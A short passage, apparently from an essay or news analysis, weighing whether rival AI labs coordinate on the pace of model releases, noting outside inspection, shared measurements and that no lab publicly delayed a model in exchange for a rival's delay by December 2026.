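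The case that rivals can coordinate rests mainly on inspection. In 2026 they accepted outside checks, shared some measurements and discussed limits, going beyond the pledges of 2023. But by early December no lab had publicly delayed a model in exchange for a rival's delay. Anthropic released two models within four weeks of Amodei's essay, and by November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases did not contradict Amodei, who had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Without an agreed speed, though, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the essay delayed any of these models.
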